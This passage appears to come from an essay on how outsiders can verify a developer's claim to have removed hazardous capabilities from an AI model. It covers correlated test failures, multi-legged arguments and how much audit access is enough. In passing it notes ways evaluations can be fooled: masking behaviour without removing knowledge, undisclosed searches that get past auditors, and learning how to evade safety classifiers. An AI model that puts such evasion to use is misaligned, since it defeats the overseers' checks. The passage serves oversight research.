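The second institute's work has added less than one percentage point, even though a reader would see two respected organisations agreeing. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) offers a loose parallel from experiments with groups of AI agents. Agents that read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when they voted or a judge with access to the original material reviewed the decision. The paper suggests recording which pieces of evidence support each conclusion. Evaluators could likewise state in their reports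 which models, data and documents came from the developer.

More tests cannot fully make up for a shared weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that, if the removal failed, the developer's material hides the failure from every test, and that the tests are otherwise independent. Five passes would then raise the outsider's belief that the removal worked to about 97%, compared with 99.9% if there were no shared weakness. Further passes would lower it, to about 94% after 20 and 91% after 30. If a model whose capabilities were removed passes 95% of the time, it should fail about one test in 20, so a long unbroken run starts to suggest that something is wrong with the tests. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, find the same effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography, and conclude that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very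 hard to reach.

Combining different kinds of evidence is a better remedy. Engineers call an argument that reaches one conclusion by separate routes "multi-legged", and they hope that one leg will hold if another fails. Littlewood and Wright examined such arguments for software in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*. For a removal claim, a recovery test on the released weights and an inspection of the filter make a better pair than two question sets, because a fault in one is less likely to affect the other. They are still not fully independent if the same engineers supplied both the weights and the files used to inspect the filter.

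All this concerns only one of the four statements in a removal claim, that the procedure removed the capability. If the four were independent, an outsider who was 90% sure of each could be only 66% sure of the whole claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found a similar difficulty with an argument about cyber misuse, and suggests that several diverse arguments for the same point might help.

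### How much access is enough

Advocates of deep access argue that without it, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has left something out. Brundage and colleagues write that public information seldom includes the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify its own work. Goel and colleagues' work on unlearning gives the argument some technical support, because they needed models' internal activity to detect what unlearning had left behind.

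Deep access does not guarantee a correct verdict. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors had access to confidential accounts. They warn of a lasting gap between the public's expectation that an audit guarantees there is no fraud and the more modest job that auditors take on. The undisclosed search that Chou and colleagues describe gets past even an auditor who has all the training data and code.

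Others would say that tests of the final model are enough, whatever its training history, because an attacker can use only that model. If a thorough recovery test fails to bring out a hazardous skill, it matters little for safety whether the developer filtered the data, trained a weak model or was lucky. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* adds that tests of behaviour need less access and computing than checks of the training process, and are easier for outside auditors to use.

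Testing the final model gives good evidence when the evaluator has the weights and chooses the attack. The evidence is much weaker when the evaluator can only send prompts, because a developer can change how a model behaves without removing what it knows. Such testing also doesn't show whether the developer's filter works, which matters if the developer uses the same filter on its next model and asks regulators for less testing. It also doesn't show whether the developer told the truth, which a regulator will want to know before relying on the developer's next statement.

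The main reasons for limiting access are security, secrecy and cost. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety classifiers learns how to get around them, and could leak or misuse that knowledge. Even a model's token probabilities can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Deeper audits also cost more, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones will bear costs that their rivals avoid.

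Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions can probably deal with most of these risks. They suggest temporary accounts, access limited to what each evaluator needs for their role, and supervised rooms for reading documents. Other industries routinely use these precautions, but stolen model weights would be harder to contain than a leaked report. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep the evaluator's work inside the developer's building or a secure enclave, but a much weaker reason to refuse the test.

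How much access a developer should give outsiders depends on how it uses the claim. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk, and that white-box access suits cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result. By that reasoning, a developer that keeps its blocking software and mentions filtering as an extra precaution can reasonably offer less access. A developer that cites the removal as its reason for publishing the weights should first let outsiders run recovery tests with their own data and settings. If it also wants credit for the filter in its next model, it should let outsiders inspect the data and the filter, and give them a complete list of the versions it trained and the tests it ran.
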